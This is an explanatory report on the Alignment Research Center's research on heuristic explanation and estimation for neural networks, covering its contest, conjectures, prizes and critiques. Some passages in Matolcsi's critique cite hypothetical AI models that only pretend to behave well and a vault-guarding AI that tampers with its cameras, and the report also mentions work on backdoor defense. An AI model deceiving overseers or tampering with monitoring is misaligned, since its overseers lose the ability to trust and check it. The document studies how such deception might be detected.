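ARC planned to approximate the network by a polynomial in its inputs and supply the coefficients as the explanation π. It believed that an algorithm could learn these coefficients while the network trained. The cumulants needed for the estimate are then an infinite sum over combinations of the coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force can approximate the sum in the available time. ARC was still looking for an efficient method for hidden layers that are large but not enormous.

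By 12 November 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had not posted anything further about the trained-layer problem on its blog. The random-network paper lists trained networks as a key open challenge. In June, Winer wrote for ARC about problems in which an estimator must be given information about a system's structure, saying that ARC did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". ARC had claimed only partial progress on the trained layer, so the lack of a further post doesn't contradict the announcement. But this was the announced problem closest to ARC's goal, and a year later ARC had published the least progress on it.

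### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In late May 2026, ARC opened the random-network problem to outsiders through AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning contests. An entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each neuron. Entries are scored on mean squared error in the final layer, and lower scores are better. Using less than the full FLOP budget reduces the score. Contestants may use any method, including sampling. ARC also encouraged them to use language models, partly to find out how much progress the models could make on a research problem with a clear numerical target.

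The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 hidden layers. Phase 1 opened on 18 June with 32-layer networks and $50,000 in prizes, as AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced. Phase 2 offered another $100,000 in prizes, including $50,000 for the best score, and closed to submissions on 17 October. Each phase also had a prize for the best algorithmic contribution, awarded at ARC's discretion. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favor mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling.

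ARC had strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but the best-performing methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Many of the documented methods run the network on a fixed set of inputs spread very evenly in all directions, which cover the space better than random inputs do. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes in detail one such entry, which scored 4.2 times better than the contest's random-sampling reference.

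*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey written with the help of a language model, is the fullest public account of the methods. It describes one team's cumulant-based estimator, which cut the error of ARC's third-order algorithm by 77%. On the same test networks, the estimator's error was still about eight times the error from using the evenly spread inputs. The team did better with a hybrid that used cumulants to correct a sampling estimate, reducing the error by about 18%.

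The survey cannot show which approach was best. The leading score after the final public rescoring was 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, about a fifth of the hybrid's, but the method that produced it was unpublished. An earlier installment, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a contestant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the contestant's own, nearly all undocumented.

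Phase 1 was a hard setting for cumulant methods. If the error depends on L/n, the ratio of depth to width, as the random-network paper conjectures, then the ratio in Phase 1 was 32/256, or 1/8, compared with 1/64 in that paper's test with 4 hidden layers. For Phase 2 the organizers chose width 1,024 and 16 layers, returning the ratio to 1/64. AIcrowd said the change was meant to make cumulant-style methods more competitive. A win for a mechanistic method in Phase 2 would therefore support ARC's methods for wide networks without showing that they can handle depth.

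The Phase 1 outcome is consistent with the matching sampling principle, which compares mechanistic estimates only with ordinary random sampling. It is weak evidence against a broader conjecture in the 2026 paper, since it comes from only a few weeks of competition. The conjecture is that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, including one that uses evenly spread inputs, if it has information about how the network's parameters were chosen. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), ARC told contestants at a July meeting that it still expected cumulant methods to win in the long run. Its most promising idea for deep networks was to concentrate computation on the few directions in which their activations vary most.

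When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on fresh networks and had not decided the prizes. A contestant wrote on AIcrowd's forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November. The organizers have promised a report comparing the submitted methods.

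## Replies, outside work and criticism

ARC had set problems for outsiders before the White-Box Estimation Challenge. It offered a prize for two matrix problems in 2023 and posted a conjecture about circuits in early 2025, and both drew mathematical work from people outside ARC. Responses to ARC's broader plans were mostly arguments about what the plans meant, including a long critique by a former employee.

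### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, there should be an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. ARC's belief that neural networks are explainable rests on the same idea. Its researchers formulated a precise version in 2023 and published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

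The statement concerns reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 4ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and in a random circuit each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing such an output. The probability that all of them miss is therefore about

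(1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(4ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property, but for simple reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

ARC conjectures that there is a checking program V that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of the circuit's size), and behaves as follows:

- for every circuit with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
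- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice serves as a heuristic argument, and V may wrongly accept a few circuits. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, for example, that every 3SAT problem with no solution has a short proof that it has none. ARC and most complexity theorists doubt this.

An earlier version used circuits that output 1 on every input. ARC dropped it partly because V could succeed without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs.

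ARC wrote that it may lose faith that networks are explainable, and change its research direction, if the conjecture is false. But the conjecture may be impossible to settle. Even if it is true, ARC expects that nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody can rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. A forum reader argued that nobody could exhibit a counterexample either, since a proof that a family of circuits has the property could serve as the advice. ARC replied that a less direct refutation might still be possible. In experiments, ARC found obvious structure in small circuits with the property, but this leaves the question open for large circuits. ARC also acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

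Another reader thought that the general principle was almost certainly false, because some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. Hilton answered that a reason can be a heuristic argument instead of a proof. He added that property P is so improbable that chance alone should not produce even one circuit with it. The reader still maintained that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them.

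A reader had an idea for bringing the conjecture's 99% closer to 100%, found it too long for the comment thread, and published it on 7 March as a separate post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). The post proves that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

In October, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) moved the question to neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They needed random networks that behave like random functions, giving unrelated outputs for different inputs. Using an approximation for wide networks, they showed that this happens in deep networks exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over standard normal inputs. ReLU averages about 0.4. Under their scaling, a ReLU layer gives two uncorrelated inputs a correlation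 of 1/π, or about 0.32, and further layers push it toward 1. Subtracting the average from ReLU, or using tanh, makes correlations fade with depth instead.

Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of 1s and −1s produces an output that is negative in every position. They took no position on whether the conjecture is true, but it appears to need a repair as stated. Each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so if the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% (1/e) of random networks have the property by chance. No program can accept all of these and reject 99% of random networks. Checking only half of the output positions would make the property rare again. The problem does not affect the theorem about activation functions.

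### The matrix completion prize

The 2023 prize came from a requirement that ARC hoped at the time to impose on heuristic estimators. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v, as is true of every covariance matrix. ARC wanted an estimator that is given only some entries of such a matrix to guess the rest in a way that keeps the matrix positive semidefinite.

That is not possible for every set of entries. Suppose four variables each have variance 1, and the specified covariances between the first and second, the second and third, and the third and fourth are all 1. All four variables must then move together, so the covariance between the first and fourth cannot be −1, whatever the missing entries are.

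In *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, ARC asked for a way to tell, in roughly nm steps, whether m given entries of an n-by-n matrix have a valid completion. It also asked for an equally fast way to find a completion when the entries come from a product AAᵀ, which guarantees that one exists. ARC offered $5,000 for a solution to either problem, or for evidence that no fast method exists. The offer was open for three months, and winners could publish independently.

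*Matrix completion prize results*, which Christiano posted on 20 December 2023, reports that nobody completely solved either problem. ARC awarded three partial prizes of $500, to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem, to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for an analysis in a forum comment, and to Shalev Ben-David for reducing the question to computing a known matrix norm.

ARC concluded that it had probably not overlooked a simple solution. It had hoped the running time would grow logarithmically with the required precision, but guessed that the growth would have to be polynomial. Reducing the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million would only double the running time if growth were logarithmic, but would multiply it by a thousand if time were inversely proportional to the error.

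ARC expected even a polynomial solution to be challenging. Twenty days later, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presented one for each problem. Angell recast the problems as semidefinite programs, a standard type of optimization problem, and used a recent method for solving them. The resulting algorithm takes about nm/ε steps, or m/ε^(3/2) if that is smaller, to determine whether a completion exists.

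The contest, which cost ARC $1,500, produced partial results and also helped persuade ARC to relax a requirement. ARC no longer expected an estimator to give a nonnegative estimate of vᵀAAᵀv for every v at once. It would accept an estimator that does so only when the arguments include a proof for that particular v. Neyman had separately proved that no fast estimator with ARC's other desired properties could meet a requirement similar to the original one, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

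### Simple Monte Carlo

A reader of *Competing with sampling* asked ARC to replace "random sampling" throughout with "simple Monte Carlo", the name for the basic method ARC meant. Many other sampling methods are more accurate. Importance sampling, for example, draws more often from the inputs that matter most and then reweights the results. The reader thought ARC's methods might even help choose better draws.

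ARC replied that a mechanistic estimator should beat every sampling method, because a sophisticated one gains its advantage by exploiting structure that a mechanistic estimator can exploit too. It also sketched an argument that this nearly follows from the matching sampling principle:

1. Take any sampling method that uses a network M and some random coin flips to produce an unbiased estimate of M's average output.
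2. Treat the whole method as a new computation M′, with the coin flips as its input. The average output of M′ is then the average output of M.
3. Apply the principle to M′. It says that some mechanistic estimator takes no longer than one run of M′ and has a squared error no larger than the variance of M′. It therefore does at least as well as the sophisticated method.

ARC said "almost follows" because it expected a technical difficulty with the version of the principle that the argument needs. The argument also assumes that the principle holds for M′, which may be a much stranger computation than a neural network.

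The reader was only partly satisfied. They agreed that removing randomness is usually a good idea, but thought the benefit came from exploiting structure, whether or not a method uses sampling. They suggested shortening the heading "Understanding structure helps outperform sampling" to "Understanding structure helps". ARC kept "sampling" in the title of its 2026 paper. Evenly spread inputs succeeded in the first phase of ARC's contest, which supports the reader's point that simple Monte Carlo is a low bar.

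### Matolcsi's account

David Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher from October 2023 to January 2025. He noticed that nobody had written down many of the key questions, which left the public and potential applicants poorly informed, and he volunteered to write them down. But he could never describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest picture of it, and he kept putting the project off. He apologized for the delay, which he considered a big part of why ARC had said so little publicly about its agenda.

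After leaving, he decided that an imperfect account was better than none and published three posts in 2025, warning that they probably contained serious misrepresentations. He thought the ambitious version of the plan had a near-zero chance of success, and reported that his colleagues usually said 10% to 20%. He thought ARC might still produce useful techniques along the way.

Matolcsi's main objection was that he saw no principled way to decide which facts about a model need an explanation. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the words occur together in its training data. Nothing inside the network explains this any further, so an explanation of the network has to accept it as a brute fact, or "empirical regularity". But if the explanation may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it is useless for detecting a model that only pretends to behave well.

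ARC's answer at the time was to let an optimization process decide, by giving the search for explanations a limited budget and rewarding it for explaining what matters. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design the reward. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search rewarded for deeper explanations could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, and never explain why the model behaves well.

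He also worried that a model's success may depend on a Python interpreter, a website or another person, none of which its weights fully describe. People normally explain the actions of others by their goals. For example, they expect a shop to have food because the staff are paid to stock it. But explaining the behavior of an AI guarding a vault only by its competence and its desire for the cameras to show a diamond doesn't distinguish an honest guard from one that has tampered with the cameras.

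Matolcsi also questioned the no-coincidence principle. The Hadamard conjecture says that square matrices of 1s and −1s with mutually perpendicular rows exist in every size divisible by 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. In Matolcsi's view, ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

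Matolcsi said that ARC had supported him in writing the posts, though much of what he wrote was negative. Hilton recommended the posts to blog readers who wanted to understand the objections.

### ARC's replies in 2025 and 2026

ARC had already publicly listed some of these problems, including empirical regularities and the allocation of explanatory effort, among the open subproblems in its October 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, but it gave each only a few sentences. Matolcsi's posts explained why these problems might be fatal.

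An ARC researcher replied that the posts described the plan and the usual objections well. The researcher defended a more limited goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works on neural networks, and thought it would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this goal required solving the problem of empirical regularities. After discussing the point with others, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right" about any realistic application, because any realistic model learns from real data. The researcher still thought the problem would be easier to tackle once a theory of explanations existed, but now favored some work on both in parallel.

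A longer answer came in 2026 from a commenter who said they were "back at ARC". This was probably Christiano, who had announced his return that year in *Returning to ARC*. The commenter said ARC had changed its view of what counts as an empirical regularity. In 2025 ARC expected to treat some purely logical facts as brute facts, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns (ARC's 2024 overview had used a similar example). The commenter agreed that this position was worrying, because a model's honesty might then also count as a brute fact.

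ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system and to accept brute facts only about the data. For example, it should be able to work out from a chess model's internals how much losing the queen lowers the model's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games. If ARC cannot explain such systems, it will no longer be able to attribute the failure to empirical regularities.

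ARC has also changed its approach to allocating effort. It now wants one explanation of the whole model, roughly as large as the model itself, which the estimator can use to answer typical questions. The estimator handles unstructured details itself, and can handle more of them with more computing time. Deciding which facts about the data to learn still poses a version of the problem, but the commenter thought ARC could learn roughly the same ones as the model does.

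This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticized, and requires ARC to explain more. The commenter said it made the agenda look much more ambitious and moved the difficulty to earlier steps. Matolcsi thanked the commenter but has not said whether the answer meets his objection, explaining that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond constructively.

### Criticisms of the format

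At least two ARC papers have passed peer review. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* appeared at the 2025 Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference, according to Dunbar and Aaronson's reference list. ARC's study of rare outputs in language models appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. In that study, ARC reports, the method inspired by its theory did better than simple sampling but no better than searching for inputs that produce the rare output. Matolcsi counted this as an early negative result for ARC's agenda. Both papers cover narrow subjects that referees can assess, whereas ARC has presented its overall plan only in posts.

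Readers sometimes do the work of a referee. One pointed out that the no-coincidence conjecture is trivial if the random circuits contain only Toffoli gates, a common type of reversible gate. Such circuits always map an input of all zeros to itself, so none has property P. ARC's definition avoids the problem by allowing every reversible three-bit gate. But a footnote to the same post makes a mistake in a short proof that property P is hard to check. ARC says that a constructed circuit has the property when the original logic problem has a solution, but the construction gives the opposite. The result still holds once this is corrected, but a referee who checked the proof would probably have caught the mistake.

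Undefined terms are a more serious weakness. Without the word "mechanistic", the matching sampling principle would be trivially true, because ordinary sampling already meets its time and error limits. ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide its own research, but an outsider who wants to refute the principle must first guess what ARC would accept. The no-coincidence conjecture, by contrast, defines all its terms, and outsiders built on it within months.

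Mechanistic anomaly detection, the use for explanations that ARC proposed in 2022, is even vaguer. In June 2026, Winer wrote for ARC that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He said he had no idea how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC did. He listed it as an optional part of the plan and mostly a low priority, although many of his colleagues were still optimistic about it.

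Winer also confirmed that the 2024 overview and Matolcsi's posts both predate much of what ARC now considers central. His own overview covers the newer distinction between facts about the data and facts about the model. But ARC explained its change of mind about logical facts most directly in a forum comment under Matolcsi's critique, where someone who followed only the blog could easily miss it.

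Publishing more often would not by itself make the work easier to follow. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visitor's account, mentions ARC's reputation for unusually abstract research. When ARC explained what the matrix prize meant for its agenda, it advised most readers to wait for a fuller update the following year. Matolcsi, who had worked there for 15 months, wrote that within minutes friends with no background were asking questions he couldn't answer. An ARC colleague disagreed that these were basic questions and said the dispute was about finer details. Matolcsi replied that Christiano and Xu always had convincing-sounding answers, but that he could never reproduce them afterwards.

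Another insider, who had spent about three months at ARC and criticized its agenda, later changed their mind in the opposite direction. Their post *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* calls itself a nuanced "I was wrong". They also said that ARC had taken the criticism very well.

Winer expects outsiders to find the newer estimation problems easier to work on. He suggested that ARC could give academics separate types of computation to study, such as transformers or Turing machines. Estimation on real-world data, the subject of Matolcsi's main objection, still requires too much background knowledge to assign this way.
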